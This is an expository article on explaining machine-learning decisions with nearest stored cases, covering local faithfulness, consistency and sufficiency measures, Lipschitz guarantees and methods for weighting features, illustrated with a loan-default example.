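# Nearest stored cases as locally faithful explanations of machine-learning decisions

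## What does it mean to explain a decision by past cases?

A case-based explanation accounts for one decision of a machine-learning model by showing similar past cases and their outcomes. Suppose a bank's software predicts that an applicant will default on a loan. It also shows the loan officer three earlier borrowers with similar incomes and debts, two of whom defaulted. Researchers have explained neural networks in this way since the late 1990s.

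The method exists because many accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the input and output but the steps between are too many or too complicated to follow. A neural network passes numbers through layers of weighted sums, and an ensemble may combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, but neither produces a reason that a loan officer could check.

The query is the input whose decision needs explaining, and the model output is the model's prediction for it. A case is a past input stored with its outcome, which is what actually happened, regardless of what the model would have predicted. The case base is the collection of all cases, often the model's training data.

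### Cases and nearest neighbours

The idea of working from precedents is older than its use on black boxes. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe case-based reasoning as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier one and reusing what is known about it. In one of their examples, a financial consultant recalls a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing a loan. In another, a physician recalls a patient from two weeks before and reuses the diagnosis. This makes sense only if the important symptoms prompted the memory, rather than something irrelevant like the patient's hair colour. The field grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory. Its first system was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, built at Yale in the early 1980s, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance.

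A full case-based reasoner retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains the result as a new case. When cases are used to explain a black box, the explanation is generally just what the retrieval step returns (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*). This keeps only the first premise of case-based reasoning, that "similar problems have similar solutions" (Leake, 1996, *CBR in Context*).

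Retrieval usually relies on the k-nearest-neighbour rule. The rule measures the distance from the query to every case, keeps the k closest, and predicts whatever outcome most of them had. For a quantity such as a house price it averages their values instead. Take an applicant who earns 40 and owes 20, both in thousands, and a case base of five earlier borrowers:

| Case | Income | Debt | Recorded outcome | Distance | Distance, debt doubled |
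|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 17 | repaid | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 46 | 12 | repaid | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| C | 28 | 25 | defaulted | 13.0 | 15.6 |
| D | 25 | 20 | defaulted | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| E | 48 | 5 | repaid | 17.0 | 31.0 |

The first distance is straight-line distance. Case A differs from the query by 4 in income and 3 in debt, so it lies √(4² + 3²) = 5 away. With k = 3, the neighbours are A, B and C, and the vote is two to one for repayment.

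That calculation treats a thousand of income and a thousand of debt as equally important, and nothing in the data requires it. A feature weight changes how much a feature counts:

d(q, x) = √( Σ (w_f · (q_f − x_f))² )

Here q is the query, x a case, and w_f the weight of feature f. Giving debt a weight of 2 and income a weight of 1 produces the last column. Case D, who owed exactly what the applicant owes, moves up to second place and B drops to fourth. The three nearest neighbours are now A, D and C, and the vote is two to one for default. Changing only the distance has changed the prediction, even though the borrowers and their outcomes are the same.

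### Global and local surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler predictor that stands in for a model to explain it. A global surrogate has to imitate the model on all inputs. The traditional way to build one is to generate as many inputs as needed, have the model label them, and train a decision tree or a set of rules on the result. The copy is readable but rarely exact. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, cite a 1998 study by Domingos in which an explanatory model kept 60% of the improvements that an ensemble had brought. A closer copy often needs more rules or a deeper tree, and past some size it becomes unreadable.

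A local surrogate has to match the model only near one query. Nugent and Cunningham illustrate this with a neural network that predicts a person's blood alcohol level from the time since they stopped drinking. The level rises while the body absorbs the alcohol, then falls, so a single straight line fitted to the whole evening describes neither phase. A line fitted only around one moment gives the right direction and roughly the right rate of change at that moment.

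*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the query (for a text, by leaving out words at random) and obtains the model's output for each. It gives each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the query x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear formula g, restricted to a few features, to keep the weighted squared error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² small, where f is the model. For the loan applicant, the formula might add two percentage points to the predicted chance of default for each extra thousand of debt and subtract one for each extra thousand of income. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful when it corresponds to how the model behaves near the query.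 A feature that matters there may matter little overall, and vice versa. They also concede that if the model is highly non-linear even that close to the query, there may be no faithful linear formula.

The k nearest neighbours can replace the formula as the local surrogate, because their vote is itself a small predictor built for one query. It can be tested in the same way as LIME's formula, by checking whether it matches the model around that query. Suppose the bank's model predicts default for the applicant above. The neighbours' vote is two to one against that prediction under the plain distance, but matches it when debt is doubled. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, similarly class a case-based system paired with a network as one type of "proxy" model, something simpler that is meant to behave like the black box.

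LIME builds its surrogate from altered copies of the input, labelled by the model, whereas a neighbour vote uses real records with observed outcomes. The vote can therefore disagree with the model because the distance is badly chosen or because the model is wrong about this applicant. The vote does not assume a linear relationship, which helps where LIME's formula fails, but it needs cases close enough to the query to be informative. Unlike a formula, a case shows all of its features at once without identifying which ones counted. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour makes them similar when the model was using the shape.

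### Where the idea came from

Researchers were combining neural networks with case-based reasoning by 1989, at first mostly to improve predictions and later to explain them. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results in early 2019, read 90 papers in full, and found 34 in which a case-based system ran beside a network on the same data to explain the network. Those 34 papers described only 21 distinct systems, and the earliest dated from 1999.

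One of these was the work of Caruana and colleagues (1999), whose network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. To explain a prediction, they looked for the earlier patient whose data produced the most similar activity in the network's hidden layer, the layer between input and output, so their measure of similarity came from the model. According to Keane and Kenny, the paper gave no detailed results on how well this worked and no trial with users.

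At about the same time, Shin and colleagues (2000) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology went further. They paired a network with nearest-neighbour retrieval, explicitly using the network for accuracy and the cases for explanation. They worked first with data on semiconductor yields and then with standard benchmarks. Because there are several ways to derive feature weights from a trained network, they also compared four of them. Later reviews of explainable AI nevertheless tend to cite Caruana's paper and omit the Korean work, which Keane and Kenny consider the more complete of the two.

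Nugent and Cunningham, at Trinity College Dublin, arrived at the idea independently. Their system fits a linear model around the query and uses its coefficients as feature weights when it searches for neighbours, an approach that came eleven years before LIME made local linear models popular. They chose to show cases instead of extracted rules partly because a case is real evidence. It happened, so in most applications its truth is not in dispute, while a user has to be persuaded that a rule is valid. They also argued that people find explanation by analogy natural, at least in some domains. On this point they cited Leake, who had argued that users may not understand or accept the rules a system cites but can look at an actual prior case for themselves.

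Nugent and Cunningham's boldest argument for using cases was that they avoid the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability that global surrogates face. A surrogate made of rules or a tree needs more rules to match the model more closely, which makes it harder to interpret. With cases, they claimed, the user sees only one or two, in the same simple form, however complicated the model is.

The second half of that argument is true by construction, but it does not show that one or two cases match a complicated model as well as they match a simple one. The 2005 paper did not measure the match. Its evidence was three worked explanations of blood-alcohol predictions, which Nugent and Cunningham themselves judged convincing. They also acknowledged that much of the knowledge in a case-based system can be in its similarity measure, where a novice will not see it. In the loan table, that knowledge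 is the weight of 2 on debt. An officer who sees only borrowers A, C and D cannot know about that weight.

### Justifying an output and describing how it was computed

Explaining a decision can mean at least two things, showing how the system reached its answer (transparency) or giving reasons to think the answer is a good one (justification). A set of neighbours may do one without the other. To make a refusal transparent, the bank would have to describe the computation inside its network. It could justify the refusal by pointing out that two of the three most similar borrowers defaulted, which would be relevant evidence even if the network had never computed a distance between borrowers.

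Supporters of the method mostly make the more modest claim that similar cases justify a decision, rather than show how the model reached it. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, pair a network with a nearest-neighbour system that takes its feature weights from the network. They describe the result as "arguably, much closer to justification than transparency", although later in the paper they write, somewhat inconsistently, that such pairs potentially provide transparency too. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, likewise present similar past examples as support and justification for a recommendation.

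Dodge (2022) argues in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* that showing similar cases is sound only when the model is itself a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to one. For any other model, it suggests a way of deciding that the model does not use. He adds that the method relates the query to the training data and essentially ignores the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the model's answer changes. In an earlier study of reoffending predictions, he and his colleagues explained each output by counting past individuals with identical features. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of those individuals had the outcome the model predicted, so the explanation counted against the model's decision.

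Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replied that the objection conflates different practices. He attributed some of the poor results to the choice of domain. One experiment that Dodge cites explained an insurance decision by describing a previous customer, Claire, who had driven for 18 years and then had an accident. Readers are right to be sceptical of that explanation, because accidents are largely a matter of chance and similar drivers need not have similar records. House valuation suits the method better because similar houses tend to sell for similar prices.

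The rest of his reply depends on where the similarity measure comes from. If it has no connection with the model, the cases can still give a user grounds to trust an answer, provided the domain is regular and the records are good. To build trust in the system that produced the answer, the measure has to reflect the factors the system used. This distinction seems right, and it answers part of Dodge's complaint, since weights taken from the model bring in some information about where its decisions change. It also means that the weights in the loan example have to come from the model. Doubling the weight on debt made the neighbours agree with the model, but an analyst who tried weights until the vote matched the model's decision would have got the same agreement and learned nothing about how the model treats debt.

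## What counts as local faithfulness for a stored case?

Taking the weights from the model is meant to make the neighbours match the model more closely. Every neighbour has two labels, its recorded outcome and the model output for that case, which the bank can get by running the old application through its current model. An analyst can check the match by comparing either label with the model output for the query, and the results can differ.

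### Three values that are easily confused

Suppose the bank's model estimates each applicant's probability of default and predicts default at 50% or more. Suppose also that the estimate crosses 50% at a debt of 16 (in thousands, as before), whatever the applicant's income. For the five earlier borrowers, that gives:

| Case | Income | Debt | Recorded outcome | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
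| A | 44 | 17 | repaid | default |
| B | 46 | 12 | repaid | repay |
| C | 28 | 25 | defaulted | default |
| D | 25 | 20 | defaulted | default |
| E | 48 | 5 | repaid | repay |

The new applicant owes 20, so the model predicts default. Under the plain distance, the recorded outcomes of neighbours A, B and C vote two to one for repayment, as before. But the model predicts default for A and C, so a vote of model outputs goes two to one for default. The two votes differ only because the model was wrong about A. If the bank lends anyway and the applicant repays, the vote of recorded outcomes will have matched what the applicant did, but only the vote of model outputs will have matched the model's prediction.

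Which label to show depends on what the user has to decide. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, built a display for bank analysts who check transactions that a model has flagged. It shows the most similar past transactions, coloured by whether each really was fraud. If many were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert. Here a neighbour that contradicts the model is useful, because the analyst wants to know whether the model is right. Weerts and colleagues add that in some fields, such as money laundering, nobody ever establishes the truth about many cases, and they recommend marking those in a different colour.

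Someone who wants to know how the model behaves needs a different test. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because an explanation should work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. However, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to score explanations, lists a fidelity measure whose designers computed it against either the true labels or the model's predictions.

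Whether an explanation is judged against a model's predictions or against actual outcomes can matter a lot. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, less than the 78% reached by a linear formula fitted directly to the costs. The network itself accounted for 87% of the variation in costs.

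In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10%. But the surrogate's price errors were larger than the network's in the middle range and smaller in the top 10%. The fidelity score therefore didn't show that the network had become the worse predictor in the top 10%. These surrogates were global, but a local one can copy a model's errors just as easily.

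Local faithfulness is always measured against the model's output, but the neighbours can vote with either their recorded outcomes or the model's outputs for them. Using the model's outputs removes mismatches caused by the model's mistakes on the stored cases, so any remaining disagreement points to the distance measure or a shortage of close cases. However, the explanation then no longer shows outcomes that really happened, which Nugent and Cunningham saw as an advantage of using cases.

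### Agreement at the query and around it

For one query, agreement is a yes or a no: the neighbours' vote equals the model output or it does not. A method's agreement score is the share of yeses over many queries. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, call a match at the query alone "local concordance", and keep "local fidelity" for a match across a neighbourhood of the query. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, measure the latter by drawing inputs evenly from a sphere around the query and scoring the surrogate on them, with the model's decisions as the correct answers. For a neighbour vote v and a model f, the corresponding measure is

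region agreement = share of inputs z in the region for which v(z) = f(z)

With stored cases, we must also decide what the neighbours predict for an input other than the query. The loan officer could apply the prediction from the three cases already on the screen to every similar applicant, or search again for each one.

When the distance doubles the weight on debt, the nearest cases are A, D and C, and their majority vote is default, which matches the model at the query. Suppose other applicants have the same income and debts spread evenly from 12 to 28. If the officer keeps the same three cases, the vote is default for all of them, but the model predicts default only from 16 upwards, so region agreement is 75%. If the officer searches again for each applicant, the mistakes are different. An applicant who owes 19 gets A, D and B, two of whom repaid, so the vote is repayment although the model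 still predicts default. The vote switches to default at a debt of about 19.5 and the model at 16, which makes region agreement about 78%.

Even 75% is less impressive than it looks, since an officer with no cases could get it by assuming that everyone nearby receives the same decision as the query. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) points to the cause: most inputs near a query fall in the same class, so a count of matching classes is lopsided from the start. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, corrects for this by comparing the surrogate with a simple reference predictor:

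skill = 1 − (surrogate's error) / (reference's error)

A skill of 1 means a perfect match with the model, and 0 means no better than the reference. If the reference is "same decision as the query", the three fixed cases have a skill of 0 and the repeated search has a skill of about 0.12.

Counting decisions also loses information near the boundary. In REVEL's example, a surrogate score of 0.49 and a model score of 0.51 count as a miss, although they are almost equal. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would count as a match. REVEL and Burger therefore compare the scores themselves.

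An explanation can fit well on average over a wide region but poorly close to the query. Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 queries where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a separate logistic formula around each. The mean squared gap between formula and network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the query. Skill, measured against a constant guess, fell from 0.742 to 0.258. The test inputs came from a bell-shaped distribution in which only about 4% lie that close to the centre, so the poor fit there had little effect on the average. Laugel and colleagues had earlier found on similar data that LIME's straight line tended to follow the overall shape of the model's boundary and was less faithful at small radii than at large ones. When they fitted the surrogate around the nearest point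 of the boundary instead, its average local fidelity on a credit data set rose from 0.67 to 0.85.

There is no standard radius for what counts as local. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues compared six methods in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) and found no consensus on what "local" means. In a companion paper, *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), they fitted surrogates at a range of radii around one query, and the coefficient of one feature changed from positive to negative. They suggest looking at several radii, since a good match over a tiny region is easy to get and of little use.

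The choice of test inputs also matters. Burger added random noise to census records and found that about 73% of the resulting records broke physical constraints, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. A surrogate's errors on impossible records don't show that it would fail on cases the bank will see. Burger also tried drawing inputs from the 150 nearest real records, which anyone with a case base can do.

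### When a nearby case must get the same decision

Sampling a region gives an estimate. A guarantee is possible if the model's score f cannot change too fast. Suppose that for any query q and case x

|f(q) − f(x)| ≤ L · d(q, x)

where d is the distance and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the score can change per unit of distance. The query's margin is the gap between its score and the threshold at which the decision changes. A case at distance d has a score within L·d of the query's. If the margin is larger than L·d, the case's score cannot have reached the threshold, and the case gets the same decision.

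Suppose the model gives the applicant a default probability of 0.80, which is 0.30 above the 0.50 threshold, and L is 2, meaning the probability can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The probability for a case at distance 0.10 can then differ by at most 0.20, so it must be at least 0.60. The model predicts default for every case closer than 0.30 / 2 = 0.15.

If a distance of 1 stands for 20 thousand of income or debt, 0.15 is 3 thousand. None of the five borrowers is that close under the plain distance, and the nearest, A, is at 0.25. The model still predicts default for A, C and D. Being outside the limit does not show that the prediction changes, because the condition allows for the steepest possible change in every direction.

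The choice of distance affects how many cases the guarantee covers. Since this model responds only to debt, an analyst can set the weight on income to zero and L stays at 2. Borrower D, who owes the same amount as the applicant, then moves from a distance of 0.75 to 0, well inside the limit. This is a more precise reason for taking feature weights from the model, because a distance that leaves out features the model doesn't use brings more cases within the limit. Shrinking every distance by the same factor doesn't cover more cases, because L rises by that factor. For example, halving every distance doubles L.

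With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, and both scores can change at once. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed around this bound, gives the safe distance as the margin divided by L√2, or about 0.106 for the same numbers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the result to other ways of measuring distance.

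The difficulty is knowing L. An ordinary network can have a large margin at the query and lose it within a very short distance, and *Lipschitz Thinking* stresses that a large margin is no evidence of stability without a known constant. Some models have no finite L under an ordinary distance. Weerts and colleagues describe a decision tree that first tests whether a transaction exceeds $10,000. Two transactions that differ only in amount, however slightly, can fall on opposite sides of that test and go down separate branches. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), which covers ensembles of trees, derives a safe radius under a distance of its own. It also points out that such a radius guarantees a stable prediction, but guarantees a correct one only if the true label is also constant within the radius. Even if every borrower within 0.15 of the applicant would be predicted to default, any number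 of them might have repaid.

The same inequality also applies from case to query. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) starts from labelled points with known minimum margins and considers every scoring function that fits those margins and the limit on change. The method returns a decision for a new input if all of these functions agree on it, and otherwise abstains. So a case with a large margin can determine the decision for everything close to it, at least where L is known.

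### Consistency and sufficiency

Region agreement is about what the model does around a query. Another approach starts from the explanation and looks at everyone who would receive it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures of this kind. Their illustration is a classifier that labels landscape photographs by habitat and explains one label, savannah, with the words "contains a zebra". If other photographs receive that explanation, they should also receive the label savannah. This is consistency. If a photograph contains a zebra but comes with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree", it should still receive the label savannah. This is sufficiency. Both are matters of degree. With e(q) for the explanation of query q, and q′ for another input drawn from those the system meets in practice:

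consistency at q = Pr( f(q′) = f(q), given that e(q′) = e(q) )

sufficiency at q = Pr( f(q′) = f(q), given that e(q) applies to q′ )

When the explanation is always the single nearest case, all the queries with the same nearest case form a cell around it, and consistency depends on how mixed the model's decisions are inside that cell. For example, suppose the model approves eight of the ten queries in a cell and declines two. For each approved query, eight of the ten queries have the same decision, so its consistency is 0.8. Each declined query has a consistency of 0.2. The average consistency in the cell is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68.

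Dasgupta and colleagues relate average consistency to the error rate of someone who guesses a decision knowing only the stored case and how decisions split in its cell. If 80% of the decisions in the cell are "approved", someone who guesses at random in the same proportions is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is 1 minus the average consistency. Someone who always guesses "approved" is wrong with probability 0.20, the lowest possible error. The random guesser's error is always between one and two times the lowest possible error.

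The calculation treats the ten queries as the whole cell. If they are only a sample, the estimator in the paper compares each query with the other nine, and the figure drops to about 0.64.

Consistency does not depend on the stored case's own labels. Suppose the borrower at the centre of the cell repaid. A loan officer who takes this as a reason to approve matches the model on eight queries out of ten. If the borrower had defaulted, an officer who took that as a reason to reject would match on only two out of ten, but consistency would still be 0.68. Consistency measures how informative the case is to someone who already knows what usually happens near it. A loan officer seeing the case for the first time does not know that, so consistency has to be used together with agreement.

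Sufficiency needs a rule for when a case applies to an input, and Dasgupta and colleagues offer two. Under the first, a case applies to an input when it is the nearest stored case. The inputs it applies to are then exactly its cell, and sufficiency equals consistency. A person cannot check this rule from the case and the query alone, because they need the whole case base to know that no other stored case is closer. Under the second, a case applies to every input within a fixed distance τ, which a person who knows the distance measure can check directly.

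Under the fixed-distance rule, the two measures can differ. Suppose the circle of radius τ around the case contains its whole cell and ten queries from neighbouring cells, all declined. Consistency for an approved query is still 0.8, because it counts only the queries that received the case as their explanation. Sufficiency also counts the other queries within τ, so it is 8 out of 20, or 0.4.

Estimating either measure requires different queries to share an explanation, so it is impossible if every query has a different nearest case. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this problem cannot always be overcome. They construct two explanation systems that look identical on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. The problem grows quickly with the number of neighbours shown. A base of 1,000 cases contains 1,000 possible single-case explanations but about 166 million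 possible sets of three. In experiments where a nearest-neighbour classifier explained itself, so that true consistency was 1, the estimate needed more data to get close to 1 when there were more neighbours or more stored cases. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves that also explained itself, the estimate needed 4,300 records to reach 0.9.

Both measures also depend on who applies. If the bank starts to attract riskier customers and the cell then contains equal numbers of approved and declined queries, average consistency drops from 0.68 to 0.50, although the model and the case base are unchanged. When Dasgupta and colleagues split a census data set into two populations with different shares of high earners, a different explanation method was the most consistent in each.

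### Matching decisions and matching the computation

The criteria so far compare decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness more demandingly, as how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They observe that tests based on matching decisions can assess that process only by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They present this as an assumption researchers rely on and leave its validity for later work.

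An explanation can match a model's decisions without showing how the model makes them. One program could compare the applicant's debt with 16, and another could look up the answer in a table with an entry for every possible debt. Both make the same decisions, so any set of neighbours matches them equally well and cannot reveal which one the bank uses. However, an explanation that implies different decisions from the model's has certainly misdescribed it.

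Researchers cannot observe a network's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. One such test for nearest stored cases is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the cases change.

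An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. The same can happen in ordinary use with stored cases that have recorded outcomes. A fraud analyst may catch more false alarms because the cases are informative about fraud, whether or not they reflect how the model works.

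Jacovi and Goldberg expect any simplified explanation to be unfaithful somewhere, so they prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, and that degree may differ from one region of inputs to another. This is a good argument for scoring neighbours separately for each query.

Even a perfect explanation of the model's computation would explain only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who explain an accurate model hoping to learn about nature. An accurate model's predictions match outcomes, and a faithful explanation matches the model, but neither accuracy nor faithfulness shows that the model reaches its answers in the way the world produces them. If the neighbours reveal that debt drives the bank's predictions, and those predictions are good, it still does not follow that debt causes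 default. Debt might just be a sign of something else, such as unstable work.

### Why the definitions still compete

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the question of internal reasoning by asking what an explanation is good for. On their view, an explanation is faithful if people who read it can better anticipate the model's answers in similar cases. They tested this on 18 language models that explained their own answers, for instance about whether a described patient had heart disease. Other language models acted as observers. Each observer saw the original answer and predicted the answer for a similar record, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

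gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. Between 5% and 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The formula is a rewritten form of Burger's skill score, with the observer's unaided guess as the reference.

Mayne and colleagues did not test stored cases, but their method is easy to apply to them. Suppose a loan officer knows that the model predicts default for an applicant who owes 20, and has to guess its predictions for applicants with the same income and debts from 12 to 28. Without any cases, the officer repeats the decision and is right 75% of the time. Cases C and D, shown with their model outputs, are both defaults and give no reason to change that guess, so the gain is zero, even though both agree with the model. If the officer also sees A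 and B, the model's predictions are default for A, at 17, and repayment for B, at 12. An officer who looks at debt would place the switch between them, say at 14.5, and be right about 91% of the time, a gain of about 0.6. On this test, a case on the other side of the boundary is more useful than another with the same prediction. The result also depends on the officer, because one who looked at income instead would learn something else from the same four borrowers.

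Definitions of faithfulness can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined criteria for explanations that score or select features. Under some criteria, an explanation does better if deleting the features it names lowers the model's score. Under others, it does better if keeping only those features preserves the score. For example, a model might decline anyone with high debt or a missed payment, and an applicant might have both. An explanation that names only the debt passes the second kind of test, because the debt alone is enough for a refusal, but fails the first, because the model would still decline the applicant for the missed payment if the debt were deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

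They attribute this to the requirement itself being incomplete. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of features does not settle what it claims about the model. Someone has to decide what the claim is, which inputs to test it on, and how to combine the results, and the use of the explanation should guide those decisions. Their argument covers only feature-based explanations, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to stored cases, because a stored case makes no explicit claim. "Borrower D owed the same and defaulted" could be evidence about borrowers, to test against recorded outcomes, or a description of the model, to test against model outputs. The method of combining results also matters. If 99% of the inputs in a region get the same decision as the query, the region scores very well on average but fails a guarantee that allows no exceptions.

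Lending law shows how a setting can narrow the choice. A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring the stated reasons to be faithful to the lender's model. Pointing to three similar borrowers who defaulted might persuade the applicant that the refusal was sensible, but it doesn't identify the factors considered, and the defaults aren't facts about the bank's model.

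## How are neighbours chosen when the model can only be queried?

An outside auditor, or a bank that bought its software from a supplier, may be unable to see inside the model but can submit inputs and read the outputs. Most of the methods below use those outputs to find which features matter near the query, and give those features more weight when measuring distance. Two others compare cases by their outputs, or by the parts of the output credited to each feature.

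### Similar applicants, different treatment

The bank's model in the loan example uses only debt. Under the plain distance, B still comes second, although the model predicts repayment for B and default for the applicant. D owes the same amount as the applicant but comes only fourth because their incomes differ.

The plain distance counts every difference between two people, including differences in features the model ignores. The problem grows with the number of such features. If borrowers differed in twenty more features that the model ignores, each varying about as much as debt, debt would account for only 1/22 of the squared distance on average.

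*LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. A classifier has the floor area and age of each house but uses only the area to decide whether a house's value is high or low. The nearest house by plain distance can then have about the same age but a quite different area.

### Weights from a line fitted at the query

Nugent and Cunningham find the weights by experimenting on the model around the query:

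1. Change one feature of the query and leave the others alone. For a number, add a controlled amount of noise; for a category, substitute another category.
2. Get the model's output for this artificial case. Repeat for every feature until there are enough artificial cases to fit an accurate line (the number needed is found by trial).
3. Fit a linear regression to the artificial cases, counting those closer to the query more heavily.
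4. Use the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign, as the feature's weight, and search the original training data for the nearest real cases.

The artificial cases serve only to set the weights, and the user never sees them.

Suppose the bank's model gives the applicant a default probability of 0.80. The probability rises to 0.86 if the debt is 21 thousand instead of 20, falls to 0.74 if it is 19, and doesn't change with income. The coefficients are then 0.06 per thousand of debt and zero for income. With these weights, D is at distance 0, A at 0.18 and C at 0.30, and the model predicts default for all three.

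Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, later objected that the method offers no theoretical reason why regression coefficients should serve as weights in a distance. A partial reason is available. If the weight multiplies the difference, as in the formula used for the loan table, each term is the change in output that the line predicts for that difference. If the line is accurate all the way from the query q to the case x, then with m features

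|f(q) − f(x)| = |Σ w_f · (q_f − x_f)| ≤ √m · d(q, x)

A small weighted distance therefore implies a small difference in model output. This is the earlier guarantee with √m in place of L. It fails as soon as the model departs from the line, and real cases are often further away than the artificial ones.

In Nugent and Cunningham's three blood-alcohol examples, the neural network uses a person's weight, gender, last meal, units drunk and time spent drinking. All the people are men who had eaten lunch:

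| Example | Query | Retrieved case | Predicted level (query) | Recorded level (case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 kg, 200 min, 9.9 units | 70 kg, 270 min, 9.6 units | 26 | 21 |
| B | 85 kg, 60 min, 4.9 units | 80 kg, 60 min, 4.9 units | 12 | 14 |
| C | 73 kg, 210 min, 0 units | 69 kg, 200 min, 0 units | 0 | 0 |

The system also uses the line to explain differences between the query and the case. In example A, a short text tells the user that the earlier drinker took longer and drank slightly less, and that both lower his level. In example B, it attributes the higher level to his lower body weight. In example C, the two men also differ in weight, but the text reports no significant differences because weight has no effect on someone who has drunk nothing. No single set of feature weights for the whole data set could fit both B and C. The researchers added training cases with no alcohol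 to make sure the network learned that body weight has no effect in those cases.

The procedure depends on the output changing when a feature changes. A predicted blood-alcohol level changes in this way, and so does a predicted probability of default. But if the bank's software returned only "default" or "repay", every small change to an applicant who owes 20 would produce "default" again. The local model's coefficients would all be zero, so every stored case would be equally close. Nugent and Cunningham implemented the procedure only for numerical predictions. They left classification, which would use logistic regression as the local model, for later.

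### Sampling at the boundary

One remedy is to collect artificial cases from much further away. The version of LIME that Laugel and colleagues tested does this by sampling from the whole range of the data, regardless of where the query is. The lines it fitted tended to follow the overall shape of the model's boundary. For one query on the crescent-shaped data, the line sloped upwards although the nearest part of the boundary sloped downwards.

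Some features influence a model's decisions everywhere, while others matter only in a small region. In a decision tree, for example, a test near the root affects almost every input and a test near a leaf affects few. If an analyst estimates feature weights from samples across the whole input space, the widespread influences hide the local ones. Neighbours retrieved with those weights will be similar in what matters to the model in general, which may not be what determined the decision being explained.

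Narrowing the sample around the query can again leave every point with the same decision. Laugel and colleagues therefore move the centre of the sample. Their method generates points in a growing sphere around the query until one gets a different decision. It then draws a new sample evenly from a sphere around that point, where both decisions should occur, and fits the line to this sample.

They compared this with LIME, and with a version of LIME whose weights they had narrowed to suit each data set. The scores are local fidelity for random forests (ensembles of decision trees), with 1 as a perfect match:

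| Data set | LIME | Narrowed LIME | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing was nearly enough on the crescents dataset, which has two features, but did little on the others. Tests on neural networks in *ExpProof* (2025) support the general point, since a variant of LIME that samples near the boundary was consistently more faithful than standard LIME.

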